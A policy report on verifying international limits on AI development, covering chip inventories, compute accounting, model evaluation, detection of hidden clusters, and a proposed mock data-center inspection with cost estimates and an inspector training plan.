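A state could break a limit on AI in four ways: by giving a false account of a cluster's work, by describing the work honestly and hoping nobody noticed it was against the rules, by leaving some of a declared cluster's work out of its declaration, or by hiding an entire cluster. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, derive a task from each: checking declared uses, evaluating models, compute accounting and detecting undeclared clusters. Compute accounting means checking that the calculations a cluster could have done match the uses its operator declared.

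The paper, written mostly by researchers at the research organization RAND, adapts this division from an IAEA framework. The division resembles the IAEA's question of whether a nuclear declaration is correct and complete. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of accelerators for several months. A cheating state would exploit whichever task the inspectors did worst, so the whole system is only about as effective as the inspectors are at that task.

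### Counting the accelerators

All four tasks are easier if inspectors know which accelerators are in the building. The closest existing work is checking that exported chips are still where they should be, which the United States does to enforce its export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) sets out the steps. Before the visit, the company sends its export license, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, delivery records and the names of the inspectors' escorts. On site, the inspectors count the chips, check the serial numbers of a random sample and go through the inventory database.

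Matching serial numbers is not enough, though. In 2026, an indictment accused three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replica servers with the right labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for real equipment that had already gone to China. During an inspection, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check everyone's credentials against the list and test whether the equipment runs.

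Inspectors would not need to probe many servers. If one server in 20 is fake, probing 59 gives them about a 95 percent chance of finding a dummy, by the same arithmetic as for a run of successful exercises. If only one in 100 is fake, they need to probe 299 for the same chance. These numbers hardly depend on how many servers the building holds, but they are valid only if the inspectors choose servers at random and recognize a dummy when they probe one.

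Inspectors would also need a reliable list of the site's hardware to compare with the racks. Existing US records show cumulative shipments, not what a site holds today. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 IAEA tools with possible AI equivalents. It rates compulsory hardware inventories as having low feasibility for now, because no central body exists to demand them.

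### Checking what the accelerators did

To check a declared training run, inspectors could choose random segments of it and have a separate cluster repeat them. If the results roughly match the developer's, the declaration is probably true. The inspectors would not have to read the code. Baker and colleagues suggest using a small "trusted cluster". The inspectors would supply and guard its computers, and the host would control what information leaves the room. Both sides would have to trust the equipment, as with the information barrier in the British-Norwegian warhead exercise.

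A dishonest developer might design its data and code so that the repeated segments match even though the full run never happened. Researchers would have to develop tests to detect this. Another method is to attach taps to the cluster's network and compare a sample of the traffic with the declared work. But taps that could capture everything would require changes to the hardware next to the chips, and simpler ones would capture less.

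The accelerators could also sign a record of their own work, which would give inspectors the clearest view of it. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough for this if a determined state tries to tamper with them. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification.

Inspectors would evaluate a model by testing, for example, whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer must not see the questions in advance, or it could prepare the model to pass, and the inspectors must not leave with the model. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential testing with OpenMined and the AI company Anthropic. Software that runs fixed tests would reveal the least, but a human inspector can follow up a strange result with a new test. Each intermediate result might reveal a secret, so one suggestion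 is to limit how much the inspectors see, perhaps even by physically isolating those who volunteer for the work.

Compute accounting would rely on sensors that record power use and other physical signs of activity. Inspectors would look for clusters that used more power than the declared work needed, or declared work that seemed to take too long. The sensors could be simple, but putting one on every accelerator would mean making and installing millions of them. One per server rack would be far cheaper but less precise, so a small undeclared project would be easier to hide.

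Inspectors would probably spend much of their time on site checking these devices. They would examine seals and camera footage, open a random sample of sensors and record who had handled them. At Jülich in 2022, trained people lost control of a single container while doing this kind of work.

### Looking for undeclared clusters

A state could hide a cluster inside a data center that inspectors already visit. The IAEA checks nuclear plants against their plans, including during construction, to look for hidden rooms and pipes. AI inspectors could do the same with data centers.

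A cluster outside the inspected data centers is harder to find. Inspectors could track random samples of accelerators from the factory to their destruction, so that nobody could secretly divert thousands of them. Accelerators sold before this tracking began would still be a problem. Satellite images, power data and tips could point inspectors to suspicious sites, but a determined state might hide its cluster underground or underwater.

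The difficulty also depends on how small a cluster inspectors must be able to find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning clusters outside monitored facilities if they have more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 accelerators. Together, 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and they fit into one rack. Knowing how to recognize industrial buildings from their cooling systems would not help inspectors much when looking for a single rack in an office.

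Employees may know about a project that leaves no visible trace. OpenAI credited 287 people for GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 for Gemini, so a secret project of that size would need many people to keep quiet. Inspectors could ask employees agreed questions and compare the answers. They could also meet them regularly in person, so that a state could not easily cut off a whistleblower. But a violator might use a small, carefully vetted group, and as AI does more of the research, fewer people may need to know.

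### Tasks and skills

The proposals contain little about inspectors' qualifications, so the column on knowledge in this table is mostly an inference from the work.

| Task | Work on site | Knowledge needed | What has to exist first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting accelerators | Check serial numbers, probe a random sample of servers, look for altered labels | Chip and server hardware, sampling, shipping documents | An up-to-date register of accelerators |
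| Checking declared uses | Choose segments of a training run to repeat, examine taps and seals | Training methods and logs, networking, computer security | A trusted cluster, suitable taps and tests for faked runs |
| Evaluating models | Run agreed tests and follow up odd results | Model evaluation and the danger in question, such as biology or hacking | Precise rules, valid tests and a confidential way to run them |
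| Compute accounting | Check sensors and compare readings with the declared work | Power supply, cooling, chip performance, statistics | Tamper-evident sensors and good estimates of the power each kind of work needs |
| Finding undeclared clusters | Compare buildings with plans, visit suspicious sites, trace accelerators | Data center design, electricity supply, satellite images | Rights of access, tips and supply records |
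| Inspecting chip factories | Estimate output and examine sample chips | Chip manufacturing | Agreed rules on chip design and production |
| Interviewing staff | Ask agreed questions and compare answers | Interviewing, languages, how AI developers work | Protection for witnesses |
| Negotiating access | Agree on routes, records and what the host may cover | Treaty law and managed access | A treaty and an inspection manual |

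Hardly anyone could do all of this well. Someone who has audited nuclear stores could probably learn to count accelerators and check seals fairly quickly. But judging whether a training log is plausible takes experience training large models, and people with that experience can earn far more in industry. An inspection team would therefore need specialists, as in a test-ban inspection, and someone who can combine their results.

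### Who may inspect, and how often

A draft treaty published with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains unusually specific terms for challenge inspections. The book argues that superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, would cause human extinction if built with anything like current techniques.

Under the draft, a party can ask the treaty's agency to inspect a suspected site, and a majority of the executive council must approve. The host then has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. The inspectors are agency staff, and both the inspected party and the party that requested the inspection must approve them. The agency works with the parties to keep lists of approved inspectors. It may carry out at most 20 challenge inspections a year in one party's territory,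 though the council can change this limit by majority vote. Inspectors may give the council only information relevant to the treaty.

These terms leave far less time than the test-ban treaty, which gives a team six days from the request to reach the border. The CTBTO calls up experts from their regular jobs, which would hardly work with a 24-hour limit, so the agency would need people on duty, probably stationed near the main data centers. Inspectors watching the gates could stop a host from driving away thousands of accelerators, but not from deleting files.

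Approving the lists of inspectors in advance, as under the test-ban treaty, would keep the inspected party from stalling, provided it could not remove an inspector at the last moment.

The limit of 20 also allows a rough estimate of staffing. If each inspection kept a team busy for two weeks, including travel and the report, 20 inspections would take 40 weeks, or most of one team's year. Inspecting the United States and China 20 times a year each would therefore take two full-time teams. The New START nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia provided for a similar pace of 18 inspections a year.

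Routine work could need many more people. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have ongoing physical access to accelerators until chips have built-in mechanisms that could reduce the number of inspections. Their agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those above 10²², so inspectors would have to distinguish training from ordinary use of a finished model. The inspectors would be resident staff, like the 30 Americans who lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left.

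### Whether inspectors could start now

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development. In reply, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argues that states could do without new tools if they gave inspectors enough access. Under its proposal for "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies, question employees and examine hardware. They would also have read-only access to messages, code, work logs and records of computing use, most of which the companies already keep. Inspectors could start with the jobs that used the most computing power and check whether these were forbidden research, using AI systems to help read the files.

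*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as deployable now, though labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a four-level scale for AI audits from Brundage and colleagues, who consider the highest levels not yet feasible. The top level, meant to detect active deception, includes short-notice inspections and destroying sample chips to test them.

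*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, is less optimistic about the present. It concludes that states could already verify some agreements, such as pooling resources for a shared project, but not rules about what data centers compute. Harack and colleagues think five years of serious effort could change this. One of their schemes needs special monitoring hardware in data centers and a jointly verified data center for confidential checks. Baker and colleagues take a position in between. They think interviews and whistleblower programs could provide some assurance with little preparation, but states could probably get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

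The two sides disagree less about technology than about what states would accept. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that a treaty might cover secret military and intelligence work, so their methods have to keep that work secret. Choussat and Khoja accept that inspectors would see trade secrets, and argue that rivals can steal most of these anyway. This argument is reasonable for a company's training methods, but it would not persuade a government that runs military programs on the same cluster.

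The proposal's claim that inspectors could reliably catch violations also seems too strong. The logs come from systems that the company controls, and a government working with the company could have them altered. Inspectors on site would make this harder, because many employees would have to keep up the deception. Secret projects elsewhere would remain a problem. To find them, the proposal relies on satellite images, electricity data, and production and sales records, but the Super Micro case suggests that such records can be wrong about where the chips are.

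*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, written by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari for Uppsala University in June 2026, would give inspectors a smaller role. It proposes continuous monitoring as the first layer, using data on electricity, chip exports and cloud services, with on-site inspections as the backstop. In the arms control agreements it covers, international institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. This difference doesn't show that remote monitoring worked better.

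They would also let unusual computing activity trigger a challenge inspection automatically, since states may be reluctant to accuse a country with a powerful ally. This is a good idea if the monitoring is accurate. But if it raises many false alarms, inspectors could use up a limit of 20 visits within weeks or start taking alarms less seriously. Inspectors who only go out after an alarm would get less practice than resident inspectors and depend more on exercises.

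But more monitoring may not bring an agreement closer. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that data collected to check compliance can also reveal how quickly a state can mobilize its computing power and where its bottlenecks are. A state that fears this will share less. The other side then has more doubts and asks for more access, which makes the fear worse. Engineers can estimate how likely a violation is to escape detection, but governments have to decide how much risk to accept. In 1963, governments rather than seismologists chose the numbers when Moscow offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban and Washington wanted seven.

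Daley wants laboratories, chip makers, cloud companies and government agencies to test verification systems together before states settle their positions. They would measure what each system detects, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning. An international group of scientists did similar work for the test-ban treaty, but it took them two decades. For AI, he suggests short, repeated rounds of testing, which could begin with separate national exercises or unofficial ones.

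## How a simulated data-center inspection could be run

As of December 2026, a limited search found no mock inspection of a data center and no joint government test of one. Governments or companies may have held one privately. The public work so far consists of equipment tests, workshops, and tabletop exercises on other subjects.

### Equipment tests and discussions so far

The closest project to a rehearsal is a testbed that the startup Lucid Computing is setting up inside a government-funded research institute. According to the company's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the testbed starts with two servers, each with eight H100 accelerators. Lucid wants to check claims about where the computing takes place, what it is for and which model is loaded. The institute's red team decides how to attack the system, and Lucid doesn't see the test plan in advance. Both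 sides agree beforehand to publish the results, including any failures.

The project will last 18 months and has no results yet. Lucid says the system is not good enough for a treaty and that nobody has worked out how to scale it from two servers to a hundred thousand accelerators. The project also tests devices rather than inspectors, who would have to find their way around an unfamiliar building and argue with the owner's lawyers. The engineering firm Amodo has a similar pilot, which uses network taps and repeated calculations on a rack of H200 accelerators (*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*).

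Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a two-day workshop in Berkeley to plan verification technology, where about 40 people mostly agreed on what a first working system should contain. The think tank RAND has run AI tabletop exercises in Europe, but the players had to deal with criminals using a government-backed model for cyberattacks (*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*).

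At least one plan for an international AI agency includes trial inspections. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes them as the fifth phase, limited to the largest clusters and expected to take a long time. It notes that the IAEA's model inspection agreement dates only from the early 1970s, well over a decade after the IAEA was founded.

A rehearsal could happen much sooner, because part of the work needs no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if states let them in. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) adds security audits and checks for signs of tampering. Checking what the chips have computed is harder. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David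 (in Somerville) (2026) wrote on 1 December that the technical tools were not ready to deploy. He says he is not an expert, but Baker and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025 and called for pilot programs and red teaming.

The exercise below is an illustration, and no source proposes it. It follows the CTBTO's order of tabletop, directed and full exercises. Any number without a named source is invented.

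### A tabletop exercise to write the rules

The first stage, a simulated negotiation, needs only a meeting room and a draft agreement. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), from VCDNP, a disarmament center in Vienna, describes a suitable format. Over three days, 25 diplomats, military experts and policymakers from every UN regional group discussed nuclear verification and simulated a negotiation. An AI version would also need engineers and company lawyers. Without them, diplomats might insist on access rights that inspectors couldn't use, or give up rights that inspectors needed.

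The players could use Daley's example of a treaty, under which the United States and China must declare in advance every training run above a certain amount of computation, and neither may carry out such a run without monitoring. The players would have to decide which records the host must keep and for how long, who may open a server, what inspectors may take out of the building, and what happens if two measurements disagree.

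They would write their answers into a short protocol. The control team would then talk them through an inspection and note each point the protocol didn't cover. It would be worth copying the second turn of RAND's exercise, when a rival model with the same capabilities and few safety constraints appeared and the players lost the leverage they had used in the first turn. Here, the control team could take away the company's cooperation halfway through and see how much of the protocol still worked.

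Several groups could play the same scenario at little cost. They would probably catch mistakes like the inconsistent checklist at Jülich.

### Checking an inventory of 10,000 servers

In the first directed exercise, trainees check a hall against its declared inventory. The control team can remove or swap declared equipment, or add undeclared equipment. It should also include some honest mistakes, such as an out-of-date inventory entry for a repaired server.

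Suppose the list has 10,000 servers and the control team has falsified 100 of them. If inspectors choose *n* of the *N* servers at random, each falsified server has a chance of 1 − *n*/*N* of staying out of the sample. The chance of missing all *d* falsified servers is then about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. Setting this equal to *β*, the accepted chance of missing them all, gives:

*n* = *N*(1 − *β*^(1/*d*))

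For a *β* of 5 percent, 0.05^(1/100) is 0.9705, so the inspectors need to check about 295 servers (10,000 × 0.0295). The formula is slightly approximate, and the exact answer is 294. *If you can't trust then verify*, a blog post on checking data centers, gives a rule that is easier to remember: after *n* random checks without a failure, inspectors can be 95 percent sure that less than 3/*n* of the items are bad. For 295 checks, that is about 1 percent.

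The number depends heavily on how small a falsification the inspectors want to catch.

| Falsified servers among 10,000 | Servers to check for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 500 | 60 |
| 100 | 295 |
| 10 | 2,589 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

Before anyone can plan the visit, the negotiators therefore have to decide how many missing or false servers would matter. If two people need ten minutes to check each server, one pair would take about 49 hours to check 295 servers, and four pairs would take just over 12 hours. Checking 2,589 servers would take four pairs more than 100 hours.

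If inspectors recognize only 80 percent of the falsified servers they open, they need to open 369 instead of 295. A directed exercise is a good way to measure this percentage, because the control team knows which of the opened servers were falsified.

Trainees should also practice drawing the sample. They could do it in front of the host just before the check, so the host sees that the choice is random but has no time to prepare.

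### Comparing computing power with the declared work

The second directed exercise covers power records and compute accounting. Trainees compare an operator's declaration with their own estimate of the cluster's work, which they calculate by multiplying the number of accelerators by each one's top speed, the running time and the utilization. Utilization is the share of the top speed that the cluster reaches in practice. It stays well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

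Take 10,000 accelerators with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 percent utilization for 30 days, or about 2.59 million seconds:

10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.59 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations

The operator has declared only 8 × 10²⁴. The difference, about 2.4 × 10²⁴, is more than twice the largest training run that Scher and colleagues would allow.

The declaration could still be complete, so a trainee who reports a violation at this point might be wrong. Average utilization may have been 31 percent instead of 40, or the cluster may have reached 40 percent but stood idle for a week. The inspectors have to find out which explanation is right.

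| Possible explanation | What inspectors should ask for | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Utilization was 31 percent | A repeat of part of a declared run on the same machines, with the inspectors timing it | The repeated part also runs at about 31 percent |
| The cluster was idle for a week | Maintenance records and the start and end of every job | Low power use on the same days |
| Someone carried out an undeclared run | A list of all jobs and users during hours with no declared work | High power use that none of the listed jobs explains |

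Inspectors should first question the 40 percent figure, which may be only a guess based on other clusters. They should also ask whether the operator left out small jobs because the treaty didn't require it to declare them. The gap may have several causes, so inspectors should keep looking after they find one. Three idle days, for example, would explain less than half of it.

Power records can't resolve every case. Lucid Computing hopes to estimate computation from power use with an error of at most 10 percent. For this cluster, a 10 percent error would be about 10²⁴ operations, as much as the largest permitted run. Baker and colleagues list predicting a given job's best utilization and power use as an open research problem.

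The trainees should work with real power data, which a commercial site may be willing to provide. In December 2025, the American research institute EPRI and its partners spent five days testing 96 Nvidia accelerators at a data center in London. The cluster had to respond to 22 signals from the electricity grid, including emergency signals sent without warning. The test was meant to show that a data center can adjust its power use to help the grid, but it also had a record of what caused each change in power, which an inspection exercise needs. The test also suggests a complication for trainees, since a sudden drop in power may have an innocent cause, such as a shortage of electricity on the grid.

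### Checking the logs

In the third directed exercise, trainees receive the logs of several training jobs, choose segments at random and rerun them on a small separate cluster. The control team can deliberately omit a job, describe one incorrectly or alter a record. It should also include ordinary problems, such as crashed jobs and incorrect clocks.

The host must commit to the records before it knows which ones the inspectors will choose. It can do this by giving the inspectors a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone edits the file but reveals nothing about its contents. The inspectors later check that the files still match their hashes. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* relies on random samples from records that the host has committed to in this way.

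Repeating a calculation doesn't always give identical results, so trainees would have to learn how large a difference is normal. Log checking is probably the easiest of the three skills to test on many people, because everyone can work on the same files and a class could get through dozens of cases in a week.

### Preparing the full simulation

The full simulation would put these tasks together in one building, with a host who wants the inspectors to leave. It might involve about 60 people:

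| Team | People | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection team | 12 | Inspect the site and write the findings |
| Host | 15 | Play the government, the company's managers, engineers, lawyers and security staff |
| Requesting state | 4 | Make the accusation and react to the findings |
| Control team | 8 | Write the scenario, plant the evidence and play the treaty's council |
| Evaluation team | 6 | Observe and judge without playing |
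| Support staff | 15 | Run the cluster, the network and the logistics |

The control team should work separately from the people who trained the inspectors and wrote the procedures, just as Lucid's red team works separately from its builders. All sides should agree in advance on what they will publish, perhaps the scores but not the technical details.

If governments took part together, they could swap roles between exercises, as Britain and Norway did. Amodo mentions a more ambitious model, the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites.

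### From the declaration to a dispute

In this scenario, a company called Lantern runs 250 servers with eight accelerators each in the invented state of Veldmark. For the first week, the people playing Lantern run real computing jobs, so the logs and power records are genuine. Veldmark then declares the equipment and all training runs above the treaty's threshold.

Veldmark's rival, Orsia, claims that the site used more electricity than the declared work needed, and asks for an inspection. The council approves. Veldmark has 24 hours to let the inspectors in, the limit for challenge inspections in *Article X* of If Anyone Builds It.

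Briefings and equipment checks take up the first day. Lantern's security chief refuses to let the inspectors connect a power meter that he hasn't taken apart. They have brought two identical meters, so he picks one at random to examine and they install the other.

On the second and third days, the inspectors check the inventory. Sampling saves less work at a small site than at a large one. If five of 250 servers are falsified, the inspectors have to open 113 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the five. They find one server that isn't on the list. Lantern shows them a repair record, and they keep both the discrepancy and the explanation on record until the supplier confirms the explanation.

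On the fourth day, the inspectors check the compute accounting. At 40 percent utilization, 2,000 accelerators would have carried out about 4.8 × 10²³ operations in a week, but Veldmark has declared only 3.7 × 10²³. The inspectors time part of a declared run and confirm that it reaches 40 percent. The power record shows heavy use on two nights with no declared work. Lantern says its researchers were running hundreds of small experiments, all below the threshold.

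The inspectors ask for the logs of those nights, and Lantern's lawyer refuses. She says a list of experiments, even without any code, would show which training ideas the company is testing and which it has given up. She has a point, because a competitor would pay for such a list, but a company hiding a forbidden run would also refuse.

### Settling the trade-secrets dispute

The inspection team's leader could threaten to walk out, as Wang Jun did in Kazakhstan. A well-prepared protocol would give him other options.

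He first asks for a list of the jobs that omits names and descriptions and gives only each job's number, start and end times, and accelerator count. Lantern agrees after an hour because the list reveals little about its research. The inspectors can now check whether the jobs add up to the missing computation and match the power record.

The inspectors still don't know what the jobs were. To check them, the protocol provides a sealed room where computers repeat a sample of the jobs and report only whether each one was within the rules. MIRI's system would keep such computers off outside networks, monitor them physically, repeat the calculations on several different machines and wipe the memory afterwards. In *If you can't trust then verify*, each side checks the data on its own computer, and the inspectors' computer may send out only a signed verdict. If a check fails, a neutral third party's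 computer or a visiting team of people could examine the same files.

That system mainly checks how an operator uses finished models. According to the blog post, training would be harder to check, because the whole data center might have to repeat its work from the last saved state. Lantern's experiments should be easier to repeat if they really are small.

A cryptographic proof might one day make the sealed room unnecessary. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a program that proves a particular model wrote a particular reply. Anthropic and its collaborators designed the proof to reveal nothing else. Producing the proofs took about 72 times as much work per accelerator as running the model normally. The extra work could be justified in a dispute about which model a company offers its customers. It wouldn't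 help in Veldmark, where the question is whether a training run is missing from the list.

Lantern accepts the sealed room. The inspectors pick 20 jobs, including the largest, but Lantern withholds three, which it says belong to a customer with a confidentiality contract. The other 17 turn out to be within the rules. The inspectors offer to let the neutral party look at the three jobs alone, and Veldmark says it will need two weeks to ask the customer.

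On the seventh day, the inspectors present their preliminary findings. The inventory is correct except for one server, for which there is a plausible explanation. The listed jobs account for the missing computation, but the inspectors could not establish what three of those jobs were. Veldmark adds a comment about the customer's rights and countersigns. The inspectors don't say whether Veldmark broke the treaty, because that is for the council to decide.

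Afterwards, the control team reveals what the three jobs were. The evaluators should judge the inspectors mostly on the findings they could have reached. Forgetting to ask for the unnamed list would be a fault in the inspectors' work or training. But if Lantern was entitled to withhold the three jobs, the fault is in the treaty or the protocol, and better inspectors could not have corrected it.

### Runs with no violation

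In some runs, the three jobs should in fact belong to an innocent customer. The control team could prepare two versions of the scenario with the same building, players and gap in the accounts, and change only what the jobs were. The inspectors would not know which version they had, or how many runs contained a violation.

If every run contained one, a team could get a perfect score by always accusing the host. Evaluators therefore need to count false alarms as well as missed violations. Suppose two teams each work through 20 cases, half of them with a violation:

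| | Violations found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Team A | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Team B | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Team A has missed nothing, but its accusations carry little information, because it accuses almost everyone. Most governments would probably prefer Team B, though a government that feared a single violation above all else might not.

False alarms matter even more if violations are rare. Suppose inspectors visit 1,000 sites, 20 of which break the rules. If they detect 90 percent of violations and wrongly accuse 10 percent of honest hosts, they will catch 18 violators and accuse 98 honest hosts. About one accusation in six would be correct. After a few years of this, a guilty state could easily dismiss a true accusation as another mistake.

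The same thing can happen in a single inventory check. If one compliant server in 100 fails the check because of a fault or a clerical error, a sample of 295 will contain about three such servers on average. In 95 percent of visits to a fully compliant data center, the inspectors would find at least one. They need a rule for following up on these failures, and the clean runs show whether the rule works.

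Evaluators should also allow "unresolved" as an answer, because inspectors who are forced to guess would learn to claim more than they know. A team could avoid every false accusation by calling everything unresolved, but its findings would be useless, so evaluators should count how often each team uses the answer.

UNIDIR's exercise at Menzingen is a precedent for designing an inspection around the absence of a violation. UNIDIR designed the procedures to confirm that the inspected items were not nuclear, and modeled them on those of New START and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe.

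A full simulation is too expensive to repeat often enough to measure a false alarm rate. By the 3/*n* rule, a team would need about 30 clean cases without a false alarm to show that its rate is below 10 percent. The team could work through that many cases in the directed exercises, especially those that use logs.

### Where to hold it

A rented cluster would be the most realistic site for checking power records and logs. The cloud company Lambda advertises clusters of 16 to more than 2,000 accelerators, with contracts starting at one week (Lambda's *From CRADA to production in record time*). But the owner might object to strangers opening its servers, and other customers might have equipment in the same hall, so the organizers would have to negotiate managed access before the exercise.

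A government center could give the organizers more control. MITRE, a nonprofit that works for the US government, has 248 H100 accelerators in Ashburn, Virginia, for federal agencies to use, according to MITRE's *Federal AI Sandbox* (2026). At eight accelerators per server, that is only 31 servers, so inspectors could check them all and would get no practice in sampling. Foreign participants might also find it hard to get in.

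A retired data hall is the third possibility. It could hold thousands of old servers, and it wouldn't matter if an inspector broke one. The control team could plant anything there, and the host's players could practice escorting inspectors and covering equipment. However, servers without power produce no logs, so the control team would have to supply logs from elsewhere.

| Site | Good for | Main drawback |
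|---|---|---|
| Rented cluster | Real jobs, power records and logs | Cost, and an owner with its own secrets |
| Government center | Security and control over the staff | Few servers and restricted access |
| Retired hall | Inventory checks, escorting and negotiation | No real computing |

Smaller teams can start more cheaply at a working data center in Sunnyvale, California, where Lucid Computing gives researchers free access to a space if they publish their results. Lucid's *Lab Access Program* recommends the space for trying out physical audits. It has one cabinet and no large training cluster, so a few people could practice installing a meter or checking seals there, but they couldn't practice a whole inspection.

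Some of the practice could be virtual. Princeton SGS (2026), a science and security program at Princeton University, has started a project on virtual on-site inspections for nuclear arms control. It presents them as an addition to in-person visits. One of its reasons is that people at sensitive sites may lose the habit of hosting inspectors, since New START ended in February 2026. This concern applies to AI as well. AI companies never had that habit, so the people playing the host in an exercise would need the practice as much as the inspectors.

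A purpose-built site might become available later. The American think tank IFP recommends that a consortium of government and industry set up shared hardware testbeds and build a fully verifiable data center. The mutually verified data center that Harack and colleagues want for confidential checks could also be used for training, at least before it opened.

### What it would cost

The rental price is the least certain part of the estimate. A search found no current public price for a short contract on a cluster of this size, so the figures below use an assumed price of $2 to $4 per accelerator-hour. As a rough check, Scher and colleagues' price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s works out to 89 cents per chip-hour if the chips run constantly for four years. The rental price also has to cover electricity, networking, the building and the owner's profit.

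| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster | 2,000 accelerators for two weeks | $1.3–2.7 million |
| Participants | 60 people for 15 days at $1,250 a day, including travel | $1.1 million |
| Preparation | 10 people for 125 working days at $1,000 a day | $1.3 million |
| Inspectors' equipment | 16 accelerators for repeating calculations, plus meters and seals | $0.6 million |
| Total | | $4.3–5.7 million |

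This is about half of what the CTBTO spent on the Jordan exercise. Each extra dollar in the hourly price of an accelerator would add $672,000 to the total. Renting the 10,000 accelerators in the compute-accounting example for 30 days would cost $14 to $29 million, so trainees should do the accounting with recorded data.

The organizers could save one to two million dollars, depending on the hall's rent, by renting only 256 accelerators and holding the inventory check in a retired hall. People would then be by far the largest expense. This seems the better choice for the first attempt, when most of the lessons will probably be about procedures. But inspectors who find an unlisted server in one building couldn't check what it was computing in the other.

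## Recruiting AI inspectors and keeping their skills current

The mock inspection in Veldmark would occupy 12 inspectors for about two weeks. A permanent agency might need 100, roughly the number that Andersson Sundén and colleagues give for the OPCW. It would have to hire many of them from companies that pay far more than any treaty organization, and then keep them up to date on chips and models that change even during their training.

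### From recruit to inspector

Much of the training could follow the practice of the IAEA and the OPCW. Most of the precedents in the table come from the IAEA vacancy notice *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)* and the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The design is illustrative.

| Stage | Precedent | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
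| Recruitment | The IAEA asks for a degree and at least five years' relevant experience | Recruits who own shares in the companies they will inspect |
| Common course, six months | The IAEA's introductory course | Data centers and compute accounting |
| Specialist track, three months | The OPCW's specialties and cross-training | Training logs and model evaluation |
| Qualifying test | IAEA recruits must pass their course, and the OPCW certifies inspectors | Many blind cases, with false alarms counted |
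| Supervised practice | IAEA recruits go out with experienced colleagues | A first intake with no experienced colleagues |
| Refresher | OPCW recertification and the CTBTO's timed tests | Material that may be out of date within a year |

Recruits could come from data center operators, chip makers, AI companies, audit firms and the existing inspectorates. Some people leave AI companies for public service. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the government, and its job advertisement *Misuse Red Team* mentions former Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind staff. According to its *Careers* page, AISI can hire almost all nationalities for technical roles, but some posts need security vetting, which usually requires at least two years' recent residence in the UK, or ten for the highest clearance. An international agency would need vetting that rival states accepted, and they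 are unlikely to accept each other's.

Shares are a less familiar problem. Someone leaving an AI company may own a large stake in it, and stock that isn't publicly traded can be hard to sell quickly. Barring that person from inspecting their old employer wouldn't be enough, because a finding against a competitor could also raise the shares' value. The agency would have to require the recruit to sell, or use them only as a teacher until they could.

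Everyone could spend the first two months of the common course on the treaty, the inspectors' rights and how a data center works. The next two months would cover counting hardware, drawing samples and compute accounting. In the fifth, recruits would practice using seals, keeping records, interviewing and negotiating, and in the sixth they would do an inspection exercise. The OPCW teaches some of these skills to inspectors already on its staff, 18 of whom took a course in diplomatic negotiation with role-playing in April 2025.

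Recruits would then choose a track. The OPCW's team leaders come from four specialties: munitions, chemical production, analytical chemistry, and health and safety. An AI agency might offer tracks in hardware and power, training logs, model evaluation, or interviews and access. Everyone should learn enough of a second track to witness a colleague's work, since the 2022 exercise at Jülich went wrong after an inspector made a decision alone.

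For the qualifying test, trainees could judge inspection files, some honest and some falsified. On a short test, the result would depend too much on luck. If the pass mark is 18 out of 20, a trainee who is right 75 percent of the time has about a 9 percent chance of passing, and one who is right 95 percent of the time has about an 8 percent chance of failing. With 60 files and a pass mark of 54, these chances fall to about 0.3 percent and 3 percent. Examiners should still look at the kind of mistakes, because a trainee who made six false accusations needs different help from one who missed six violations. Examiners would also need new files for every intake, since trainees talk to people who have already taken the test.

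Supervised practice has no obvious substitute. The first graduates might have no real inspections to attend, and nobody at the agency would have conducted one. The agency could borrow people from the IAEA and OPCW to supervise the graduates' work on seals, records and negotiation. It would have to rely on people who already examine AI companies to supervise the computing work.

### Places for states without an AI industry

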